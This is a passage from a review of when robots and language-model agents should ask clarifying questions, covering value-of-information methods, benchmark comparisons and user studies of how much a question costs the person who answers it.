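A procedure that tracks only the agent's beliefs can also miss part of an answer's value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats a change in the agent's permissions as a separate effect of an answer. A robot might be certain that the papers belong in the recycling bin but need the owner's approval to throw anything away. "Yes, go ahead" is then valuable even though the robot learns nothing new about what the owner meant.

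### The exact formulation and why agents approximate it

The eight steps are a shortcut for solving a larger planning problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the true state. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes afterwards, and the rewards. When an instruction is unclear, the hidden part of the state is the person's intention. Asking a question doesn't change that intention, but the agent observes the answer. A physical action changes the world and earns a reward that depends on the intention.

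Because the agent can't see the state, it plans from its belief. As before, *V*(*b*) is the expected result of acting now under belief *b*. Let *W*(*b*) be the best expected result if the agent may first ask as many questions as it likes. Then *W*(*b*) is the larger of two quantities:

- *V*(*b*), the result of acting now, and
- the highest value, over all possible questions *q*, of Σ *p*(*y*) × *W*(*b* after answer *y*) − *c*(*q*).

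The definition of *W* includes *W* itself because the agent can ask another question after any answer. The eight-step procedure replaces that inner *W* with *V*, so it values each question as if the agent had to act as soon as it heard the answer.

Planning with a POMDP is more practical when the problem is small. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) used one for a robot that had to infer a new task from a human teacher. The task involved moving a single object, and the teacher could give only binary approval signals. An experiment with real users and a virtual robot suggested that the robot could infer the task accurately and cope with the teachers' mistakes. The cost function penalized uncertainty itself, so the robot's objective was closer to information gain than to value of information.

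The problem is far larger in ordinary language because nobody can list everything a person might mean by a sentence, every question an agent might ask, or every reply it might get. The agent also needs to know how likely a person with a given intention is to give a particular reply, and it has no reliable source for those probabilities. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) adds that a robot in an unknown building is also uncertain about its surroundings. The robot can't compute an exact belief, because that belief would have to cover continuous positions and an open-ended vocabulary of objects.

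Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start with an assistance game, in which the user and the agent share a goal that only the user knows. They then fix a model of how the user behaves, which turns the agent's side of the game into a POMDP. Even an exact solution to the POMDP would therefore be the best policy only for users who behave like the model.

### Fixed limits and confidence thresholds

An agent can also use a simpler rule to decide when to stop asking, without estimating the value of a question. It can ask a fixed number of questions and then act, or ask until its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90 percent. The dialogue robot in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) chooses each question for its expected information gain, but stops only when the user has confirmed every part of the command, such as which object to bring and to whom.

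Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information method with fixed limits and confidence thresholds. They also included an agent that never asked and one that judged for itself when it knew enough. They used two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks:

- identifying one of 100 animals
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real doctor-patient chats
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices
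- buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request

The researchers chose to deduct 0.01 or 0.05 points for every question. They combined the animal and disease games into one score, which appears from the published figures to include ten animal games for every disease game. The table shows the scores with GPT-4.1 after the deductions. For fixed limits and confidence thresholds, it shows the best result among the settings they tried.

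| Method | Guessing games, cost 0.01 | Guessing games, cost 0.05 | Flights, cost 0.01 | Flights, cost 0.05 | Shopping, cost 0.01 | Shopping, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model judges for itself | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed limit | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
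| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The method did best on flights. At the lower penalty per question, it earned as much reward as an agent that always asked four questions, but asked only 1.5 on average. In shopping, asking helped so little that the agent that never asked did best at the higher penalty.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show five settings in which another method scored higher. Two are the losses at high question costs described earlier. The other three shortfalls are small, so they seem to have been counted as matches. The scores also differ between tables for what looks like the same setting. With Gemini at a cost of 0.01, the method scored 7.38 on the guessing games in one table and 8.64 in another. If these are repeat runs, narrow wins and losses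 are weak evidence of which method is better.

The advantage over simple rules is easier to see in the tuning those rules need. With GPT-4.1, the best confidence threshold tried was 90 percent for the guessing games and 70 percent for flights. For shopping, it was 90 percent at the lower cost and 70 percent at the higher one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar variation when they tuned a threshold on how concentrated the belief was, on a scale from 0 (all interpretations equally likely) to 1 (certainty). When users could correct the agent, the best threshold for the language model Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.25 to 0.85, while the best one for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.85 to 0.65. These results give little basis for using a threshold tuned for one model or setting in another.

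In the earlier medical case, the agent with a confidence threshold stopped after nine questions, when it was 90 percent sure that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, but it was wrong. The value-of-information method estimated that another question was worth 0.70 points, 14 times the 0.05-point penalty for asking. It kept asking until the estimate fell to 0.04, and by then it had reached the right diagnosis, constipation.

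The method can also stop asking too soon. In the animal game with the lower penalty per question, an agent that always asked 20 questions was right 87 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, against 76 percent for the value-of-information agent, which asked about 12. The eight extra questions added 0.08 points in penalties, but the higher accuracy gained 0.11. On flights, when the actual penalty was 0.05 per question, a version that assumed 0.01 did better than the version that used the correct figure (0.28 against 0.25). The method seems to have undervalued questions in these cases, although it probably overvalued them at the highest penalties.

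These tests didn't closely examine the problem of missing interpretations, because the agent had a list of every possible answer in the guessing games and chose among three flights in the flight task.

### When the user can correct the agent

REVOIR compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The value of asking is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the user's effort in reading the question and replying. The value of acting is the expected result of acting now plus, if the user can correct the agent, the expected gain from a second attempt. That gain depends on the probability of a correction, which REVOIR sets at one minus the weight of the most likely interpretation.

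Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one is worth 0, and the agent thinks its best interpretation is 70 percent likely to be right. Replying to a question or correcting an answer takes the user effort equal to 0.1 points, and either one leads to the right answer. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the agent's answer is final, answering now is worth 0.7 on average, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct the answer, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97, so the agent should answer without asking. Answering now is worth more in this case because the user has to make a correction only 30 percent of the time, but would always have to reply to a question.

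Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One example is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", where the user may mean the 1947 film or a remake. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, simulated the user and graded the answers. The agent could ask up to ten questions, and in one version of the test the user could make up to five corrections.

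The penalty for asking a question depended on the message's length. It was zero up to a set number of words, then rose steadily to 1 at twice that number. The table shows the average number of questions and corrections per conversation when REVOIR ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Free words per message (agent / user) | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
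|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.63 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

With corrections, the number of questions fell by about half or more in every row. With the tightest word limit, though, the user had to step in slightly more often overall, because the corrections outnumbered the questions they replaced. Correctness was slightly higher, at about 0.56 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 without corrections.

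The version that pursued information gain had a best score of 0.577, compared with REVOIR's best of 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed 3.6. For most users, an improvement of less than 0.01 would hardly justify nearly twice as many interruptions.

How much corrections help in practice depends on whether people notice mistakes. To check the simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read logged conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, the answer seemed satisfactory to people but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users might not correct such errors. If so, an agent that relied on their corrections would guess too often.

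REVOIR also didn't always give the best answers. When corrections weren't possible, its highest score with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.553. An agent that generated 20 candidate responses, took a majority vote on whether to ask, and then picked the best response scored 0.564. That agent asked roughly as many questions as REVOIR but processed more than three times as much text. A plain agent that decided whether to ask in one pass scored 0.541 and processed far less text than REVOIR. An agent that never asked scored 0.495, and one that could see the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619.

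In the test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model tended to respond to ambiguous questions with long answers that covered several interpretations, without asking anything first. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. These answers scored higher than those of the agents that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalize length. Such a list may satisfy a search user, but a robot that is unsure where some papers go can't put them in both the drawer and the bin.

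### A test in a simulated kitchen

The second test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a benchmark in which a robot prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation. The user has preferences that the robot doesn't know, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first, and the robot's score is the share of these preferences it satisfies. Llama 3.1 70B controlled the robot and played the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the results for the other methods from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

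| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned for the task | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Robot that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy (a language model with extra training on this task), which satisfied about 44 percent. The examples were the familiar users' true preference profiles, so REVOIR's 58.8 percent score for those users partly reflects having the answers available. The comparison on new users is fairer, and REVOIR still led by 13 percentage points there. Without examples, it led by nearly 7 points.

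Much of this gain came from how REVOIR represented its belief. One version considered six complete preference profiles at a time. Without examples, it satisfied 33 to 36 percent of preferences, no better than a plain agent that asked about as often. A version that gave each of 16 possible preferences its own probability satisfied 49 to 52 percent with the same rule for asking. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences can combine in 65,536 ways, so a list of six profiles will almost always leave out the right one, and calculating the value of a question then helps little.

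Some features of the test probably favoured REVOIR. The same language model played the user and predicted the user's answers, with nearly identical instructions, so the answers may have been unusually easy to predict. REVOIR was also instructed to prefer open-ended questions, which can take more effort to answer than yes-or-no questions, so the number of questions may understate the burden on the user. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went along. A robot that finds the milk has run out halfway through making breakfast would need to ask then, and REVOIR can't yet plan for that.

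### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether spending more time reasoning before responding improves a model's decisions about when to ask. They used ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes out a thought and then decides what to do, without calculating probabilities or costs. They ran it with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

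Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the request. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The prompts may also have influenced the agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, almost stopped asking when users could correct it, but the prompt for that version of the test told the agent it could answer sooner and learn from feedback. The reasoning models tested were also among the smaller ones in their families, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models.

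### Looking only one question ahead

An agent that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the papers belong in one of four drawers, two on the left of the desk and two on the right, and the robot considers all four equally likely. Using the wrong drawer wastes ten minutes. Leaving the papers in a neat pile wastes four, because the person then has to put them away. Guessing would waste 7.5 minutes on average, so the robot should leave the pile if it doesn't ask.

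Now suppose the robot can ask only yes-or-no questions, each taking half a minute. "Is it on the left?" would narrow the choice to two drawers, but guessing between them would still lose 5 minutes on average, so the robot would leave the pile anyway. The one-step calculation therefore gives the question no value, and the robot never asks it. A second question, "Is it the top one?", would then identify the drawer, and the two questions together would take one minute and save four.

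This limitation matters most for agents restricted to short, closed questions, because an open question such as "Which drawer?" avoids it. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent in this way but allow it several rounds of questions, which might explain why it stopped too early in the animal game. Lu and colleagues allow only one question, so looking one question ahead is enough for their robot.

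*Depth or Description?* (2026) compares one-step value of information with searches that look several questions ahead. The work grows quickly with depth. With five possible questions and five simulated answers to each, an agent must consider 25 exchanges for one step, 625 sequences for two and 15,625 for three. A method called rollout simulates what follows each possible first question, using a fixed rule to choose the later ones. In the four-drawer example, a suitable rule would lead the simulated agent to ask "Is it the top one?" next, and the simulation would show that the first question was worth asking.

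REVOIR's results in the kitchen may reflect the same limitation. The penalty for each question there was only 0.05 percentage points, so a question was worth asking if it improved the expected score by more than that. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although a robot that knew the preferences did almost 10 points better with new users. More questions might not have helped, since the agent that always asked used 22 and still did worse.

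### Simulated users and chosen costs

No real people answered the agent's questions in the comparisons by Dong and colleagues or Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. The people who checked REVOIR's simulated user only read transcripts. When they preferred one of two answers, their preference matched the automatic grader's in 41 of 57 cases. That is well above chance, but it is weak support for differences of a hundredth of a point between methods.

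Researchers can check an agent's estimates more directly in tasks where they can calculate what each missing fact is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent must plan from incomplete records while an operator holds the missing facts. Each task is a mathematical optimization problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan would be without a given fact. Researchers can therefore tell, without relying on anyone's opinion, when an agent has wasted the operator's time by asking about a fact that wouldn't improve the plan.

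The solver can't determine how much an interruption bothers the operator. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they call a simplification because they consider measuring mental effort an open research problem. In the kitchen test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a tiny penalty, mainly to prevent endless questioning. For factual questions, they use a word-based penalty that is zero for any short question, even one that interrupts a phone call or wakes the user.

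## What a question costs the person who answers it

The earlier examples assumed that answering "Drawer or shelf?" takes the person half a minute. Saying "shelf" takes about a second, but the person may first have to stop reading and work out which papers the robot means, and then has to find their place again. Several studies with real people give usable figures for how long an answer takes, but much less definite ones for annoyance and the effort of getting back to work.

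### The parts of the cost and how researchers measure them

The person hears or reads the question, works out the answer, gives it, and goes back to what they were doing. They may also be annoyed, and the annoyance can outlast the exchange.

Researchers usually time the first three parts together, from when the question appears to when the person submits an answer. This response time is easy to record and in a unit that the break-even rule can use, but it leaves out the return to the interrupted task.

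Researchers can measure how much attention a question takes by giving people a second task, such as remembering words, and checking whether questions make them do worse at it. They also use workload questionnaires. The best known, NASA-TLX, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. To measure annoyance, they mostly ask people to rate how distracting, frustrating or helpful the robot was.

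These measures can give conflicting results. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people give a learning program different kinds of feedback. Half worked on image captions. They typed a caption, gave a proposed caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two, or marked the parts of the image that best justified a caption. While doing this, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower key presses are supposed to mean that the main task is taking more attention.

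People rated marking the image as the most demanding and frustrating of the four, and it took them the longest. But they pressed the key fastest during that task, so a designer who looked only at reaction times would have thought it the least demanding and picked the kind of feedback that people ranked last. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted faster because spending longer on the main task gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle.

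### A robot that asks where someone is going

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a robot's question disrupts what a person is doing. The 30 participants were students aged 18 to 22. In each trial, the student had 30 seconds to memorize ten related words, such as cities or fruits, and then walked across a room to one of four stations to write them down. Each station required a different colour of pen, which a wheeled robot fetched. While the student was walking, the robot asked where they were going. A hidden operator controlled the robot and had it bring the right pen whatever the student replied.

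Each station's name was made up of three shapes, such as cross-triangle-pentagon. The robot asked one of three questions: whether the student was going to a particular station, whether the name of the student's station included a particular shape, or "What station are you going to?" It asked at the start or in the middle of the walk, from a distance of 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres. Each student did one trial without a question, then went through the same 15 combinations in random order, which gave 450 trials with questions.

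The questions barely affected recall. Students remembered 7.53 of the ten words on average in the first trial, which had no question. With questions, the averages for the different distances, timings and wordings all fell between 7.49 and 7.58. Mannem and colleagues made 27 comparisons with the first trial, using three measures of memory, and found only one statistically significant difference. When the robot asked from five metres away, 95.7 percent of the words students wrote down were correct, compared with 97.9 percent without a question. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 27 comparisons.

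Students rated the robot less helpful after every type of question than after the trial without one, though often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They rated it significantly more distracting only when it asked the open question or spoke from five metres away. The timing of the question made no clear difference, and comfort ratings didn't change significantly in any condition.

The trial without a question always came first, which weakens both findings. If students got better at memorizing with practice, the improvement could have hidden some harm from the questions. Mannem and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that students were more alert in the first trial, but argue that the rests between trials dealt with this. They also note that a difference wouldn't show up if the memory task were much too hard or too easy. Each exchange lasted only about five seconds, so the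 result is weak evidence about longer questions.

Boredom alone could also have lowered the robot's helpfulness ratings, because students had seen 15 similar trials by the end. The helpfulness score included an item about the information the student had given the robot, and the distraction score included one about the robot's question, but neither item makes much sense after a trial without a question. The robot also brought the right pen regardless of the reply, so students had to answer its questions without ever seeing an answer prevent a mistake. People might rate a robot more favourably if they could see that its questions saved them trouble.

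The evidence that open questions are more distracting than yes-or-no questions is also indirect. Mannem and colleagues compared each type with the trial with no question, but don't report comparing the two types directly. Their explanation is still plausible, because a student answering the open question had to recite three shapes while trying to remember ten words.

Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close to the person, even if the question may turn out to be unnecessary, because it may otherwise have to ask from farther away. Whether it should ask early depends on how often waiting would make the question unnecessary. Suppose the burden on the person is equivalent to 0.5 minutes if the robot asks now and 0.8 minutes if it asks later, and there is a 50 percent chance that the person's path will reveal the destination in the meantime. If waiting does no other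 harm, its average burden is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 minutes, so the robot should wait. Asking early would be better only if the later question were more than twice as burdensome as the early one.

### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and the order of questions

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open and yes-or-no questions in an online study with 20 people. The paper's system is for a robot that must find one particular object when several fit the request, such as "Find the cabinet" in a home with several cabinets. Participants looked at a picture of the target object and answered questions about it. They pressed a "yes", "no" or "don't know" button for yes-or-no questions and typed replies to open ones.

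People took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one. All 20 participants were faster with yes-or-no questions and preferred them overall. Each participant compared the two formats for five objects, and participants favored yes-or-no questions in 96 of the 100 comparisons.

Some of this preference may come from the number of questions. Each person answered 13 yes-or-no questions but 27 open ones, because Kwon and colleagues kept the question sets produced by two different robot systems. At the median speeds, answering all the yes-or-no questions would take about 35 seconds, and answering all the open ones about four minutes. Pressing a button is also easier than typing, though that advantage would disappear if people spoke to the robot. But the median open answer was a single Korean word of three characters, so much of the extra time probably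 went into reading the question and deciding what to say.

At these speeds, an open question takes about as long as three and a half yes-or-no questions, so it is quicker when it replaces four or more. A robot choosing among four equally likely drawers needs only two yes-or-no questions, which take 5.4 seconds, so asking "Which drawer?" would be slower. With 16 drawers, it would need four yes-or-no questions, which take 10.8 seconds, and the open question would be slightly faster.

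Open questions aren't always harder for people to answer. In Koppol and colleagues' captioning task, people felt more confident about the captions they typed themselves than about their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though they still preferred giving ratings. But with a simulated lunar lander, they preferred demonstrating a landing to judging one.

Simulated users can give much longer answers than real people do. When a language model played the user in one of Kwon and colleagues' tests, its answers to open questions averaged about 110 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the open answers from real people, 89 percent had no more than three words. Korean words and tokens aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap. If designers relied on the simulated answers, they would overestimate the burden of open questions, and their agent would ask too few of them.

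When a robot has many questions, their order can also affect how hard they are to answer. A common method, called uncertainty sampling, has the robot ask next about whatever it is least sure of. In a home, this could mean a question about forks, then one about phone chargers, then one about spoons. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing questions only for their benefit to the robot can slow people down or cause them to make more errors. They designed a strategy meant to reduce the person's workload by considering how the questions follow one another, and another that combines this with uncertainty sampling.

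In a user study by Racca and colleagues, 26 people interacted with NAO, a small humanoid robot that used these strategies. The researchers report that the combined strategy was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. A robot may therefore benefit from asking a slightly less informative question if it follows naturally from the last one.

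Harder questions are also worth less if they lead to more wrong answers, as explained earlier.

### Asking during a task or afterwards

How hard it is to return to a task depends on when the interruption comes. Someone adding up a column of figures may have to start again if a robot speaks when they are halfway down, but loses almost nothing if it waits until they have written down the total. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the burden of an interruption depends on how it is timed relative to the boundaries between parts of a task. Such research has also used the structure of a task to predict how hard it will be to resume.

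Hu and colleagues studied the timing of a robot's questions with 18 people, who put away household objects in a laboratory set up as a home. The people wore smart glasses that showed the robot what they were looking at. The robot needed to learn facts such as who owned a mug, what they drank from it and where they kept it. Each person put away three sets of five objects. With one set, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third, it asked as they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions about each object, and the order of the conditions varied between people.

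The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden.

| Rating | Person decides what to say | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
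| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions. In a study of 18 people, this suggests that any difference was small compared with the variation between people, but it doesn't show that the workloads were equal. The robot's questions clearly reduced one burden, because people no longer had to work out what information the robot needed.

People had less need to recall their earlier actions when questions came during the task instead of afterwards. One person said there was nothing to remember with the object in hand, while another, answering afterwards, went back to the table to look. This finding is less secure than the first because it depends on a single questionnaire item. Hu and colleagues had meant to combine three items, but the answers didn't agree well enough. The later questions also came all at once and away from the table,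 so the delay may not have caused the whole difference.

The evidence on interruption is even weaker. The difference across all three conditions was not significant (*p* = 0.096), although the difference between asking during the task and asking afterwards was just significant at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.046). Slow software may have caused some of the disruption. One participant moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

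Even so, 11 of the 18 people preferred questions during the task, 5 preferred them afterwards, and 2 preferred to decide for themselves what to say. Some of the 11 admitted that the questions caused pauses, but thought this was better than having to remember things later. Other participants wanted to finish first and answer in comfort. An agent that followed the most common preference would ask many people at the wrong time.

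These results apply only partly to unclear instructions, because the robot was collecting facts for later use and its questions could wait. A robot that doesn't know whether papers go in the drawer or on the shelf has to ask before it puts them away, although it may be able to wait until the person reaches the end of a page. Hu and colleagues recommend that a system check again, just before it asks, whether the person can conveniently answer. One of their participants wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tested a version of this idea with a robot that asked a question only when its teacher requested one.

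A robot with several questions can also save them up and ask them together. Kwon and colleagues tested this in a second online study with 20 people, who could do other work until a sound announced each question. In one condition, a question arrived about every minute. In the other, people waited nearly three minutes and then got all three questions about five seconds apart. The total waiting time was similar in both.

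Fourteen of the 20 people preferred to get the questions together. This suggests a preference, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 12 percent of the time even if people had none. The median response took 5.3 seconds when the questions came together and 6.3 seconds when they came separately, but only 12 people were faster with them together. The response times leave out the effort of returning to other work after each question, which is where asking everything at once should help most.

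### Turning the measurements into *c*

The simplest choice for *c* in the break-even rule is the response time. In Kwon and colleagues' first study, this was 2.7 seconds for a yes-or-no question, or 0.045 minutes. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, the break-even error probability is about 0.5 percent, so the robot should ask about almost everything.

The next table shows how this changes as *c* includes more of the burden. The response times come from Kwon and colleagues' study, and the other figures are illustrative.

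| What *c* includes | *c* | Break-even error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a yes-or-no question | 2.7 seconds | 0.5% |
| Answering an open question | 9.3 seconds | 1.5% |
| Answering a yes-or-no question and taking a minute to resume work | 62.7 seconds | 10% |
| The same, plus annoyance as bad as losing 30 seconds | 92.7 seconds | 15% |

Whether the person is busy affects the result much more than the form of the question does. A robot with a 5 percent chance of error should ask someone who is idle, whether the question is open or closed, but should guess if the person would need a minute to get back to work afterward. Response time alone is therefore a reasonable value for *c* only when the person isn't doing anything else and doesn't mind being asked.

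To add a penalty for annoyance, someone has to convert a feeling into minutes. Ratings can't do this directly. The students in Mannem and colleagues' study rated a questioning robot as less helpful, but a drop of half a point on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any number of minutes. The comparison with lost time suggested earlier is a better method. A researcher could vary how long people would have to spend moving the papers themselves until they have no preference between that and answering the question. That length of time measures the whole burden of the question, including the time needed to answer, so the agent shouldn't add response time again. The main weakness is that the value applies to one person in one situation, and someone who doesn't mind a question while tidying may mind it a great deal during a phone call.

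With a fixed *c*, the tenth question of the day also counts the same as the first. If people become more irritated with each question, *c* should rise. Suppose the robot expects to lose 4 minutes if it guesses now, and each answer would halve the expected loss. The first four answers would save 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 minutes. If *c* is 0.4 minutes for every question, the robot should ask three. If *c* is 0.4 minutes for the first question, 0.8 for the second and 1.2 for the third, it should ask only two.

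A penalty that rises with every question can be too high when questions are asked together, because the person has to stop work only once. If stopping and resuming takes 60 seconds and each answer takes 5, three questions asked together take 75 seconds, while three asked separately take 195. An agent can account for both the single interruption and the person's growing annoyance by counting the interruption once and raising only the annoyance penalty with each question. It would need to count questions across tasks, since the person's patience doesn't reset with every new instruction.

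Some systems set a limit instead. The robot in Kwon and colleagues' main simulated test could ask up to four questions. This is easy to explain to users and prevents endless questioning, but it puts no penalty on the first four questions and rules out a fifth, however much is at stake. The word limit that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used has a similar effect, because it doesn't penalize short messages.

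Word counts are also a poor measure of effort. In Kwon and colleagues' study, a typical open answer was only one word long but took more than three times as long as pressing a button. In Mannem and colleagues' study, the open question was shorter than the one that named all three shapes of a station, yet only the open question made the robot seem significantly more distracting. A word limit mostly reflects the time people spend reading and typing long messages, so it suits a chat program better than a robot that asks short questions aloud.

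A household robot could combine the main parts of the burden in one estimate:

*c* = response time + (chance that the person is busy × time to resume) + annoyance penalty.

Suppose a yes-or-no question takes 3 seconds to answer, the person has a 30 percent chance of being busy, and a busy person needs 60 seconds to resume. Suppose also that annoyance adds a penalty of 10 seconds for each question the robot has already asked that day. The expected burden is 3 + 0.3 × 60 = 21 seconds for the first question and 51 seconds for the fourth. If a wrong guess loses ten minutes, the error probability above which asking is better than guessing rises from 3.5 percent for the first question to 8.5 percent for the fourth. Some measurements support the 3-second estimate, but the robot would have to learn the other figures from the people it works for.

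## How often people answer, and how many questions they accept

A question helps only if the person answers it. The person may ignore the robot, wave it away or have already left the room. In two experiments with real people, the compliance rate was nearly 80 percent for one robot's questions and about 30 percent for another's requests for help. The robots asked for different things, and the people had different reasons to help, so neither figure is a general estimate of how often people respond to robots.

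### Answering, answering correctly, not minding and coming back

A designer who looks at only one measure of how people respond to a robot's questions could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a household robot asks its owner ten questions in a week. She answers eight, a compliance rate of 80 percent, but two of her answers are wrong, so the robot gets only six correct answers. She tells a researcher that she doesn't mind the questions, but a month later she has stopped using the robot.

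Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how often people answer questions and how often their answers are wrong. People's opinions of the questions help estimate only the annoyance penalty. The best evidence that a robot asks an acceptable number of questions would be that people keep using it, but that takes weeks or months to observe, and the experiments below lasted a single session for each person.

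### A robot that questions its teacher

Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. The teacher put two paper shapes in front of Simon and said whether they fitted the concept. A house, for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Simon asked questions such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" To answer, the teacher had to make the swap and say whether the new pair fitted the concept. The researchers told the teachers they didn't have to do what Simon asked.

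In an earlier pilot, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had the robot Simon ask questions with gestures alone, and saw signs that constant questions upset the balance between teacher and robot. The new experiment therefore varied how often Simon asked, with every participant teaching it in four modes. In the first, Simon never asked. In the second, it asked after every example. In the third, it asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being useful or when few useful ones were left. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

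Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, gives the results.

| When Simon asked | Questions per session | Share answered | People who taught the concept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | 6 of 24 |
| After every example | 6.46 | 78.82% | 24 of 24 |
| Under set conditions | 3.04 | 68.61% | 23 of 24 |
| Only when invited | 3.29 | 65.55% | 20 of 24 |

People answered the largest share of questions when Simon asked constantly. The researchers had expected the share to be higher when Simon asked less and left people more control. Even when people invited the questions, they declined about a third of them.

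This seems to be largely because some questions were pointless. Simon could ask for only one shape to be swapped at a time. To get a pair in which both shapes were different, it had to ask for an intermediate pair first, and it could often already classify that pair. Some teachers noticed this when they tested Simon on the pair it had requested and it answered correctly. When Simon asked only under set conditions, few useful pairs were left by the time it asked, so it needed the intermediate step more often.

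Cakmak separates the two kinds of question for two of the modes. The compliance rates below follow from those figures.

| When Simon asked | Share of questions that were pointless | Useful questions answered | Pointless questions answered | All questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every example | 7% | 84% | 9% | 79% |
| Under set conditions | 26% | 87% | 17% | 69% |

When Simon asked less often, people were slightly more likely to answer each kind of question, but the overall answer rate was ten percentage points lower because a much larger share of the questions were pointless. The differences between the two modes for each kind of question are too small to rely on, since Simon asked only about 155 questions in one mode and 73 in the other. In both modes, though, people answered useful questions far more often than pointless ones. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good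 Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) conclude from this work that teachers sometimes ignore a robot's questions, particularly when they think a question is bad.

Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that a teacher who has been in charge from the start may be reluctant to give up control. Even a useful question can seem out of place to someone following their own plan. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of pointless questions. It also paired each mode with the same concept for everyone (a snowman for constant questions, an alien for questions under set conditions), so some of the difference between modes may come from the concepts.

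The results suggest that the answers were mostly correct. All 24 people taught Simon the concept exactly in the constant mode. Simon's learning method could recover from a few mistakes, but not everyone would have succeeded if wrong answers had been common.

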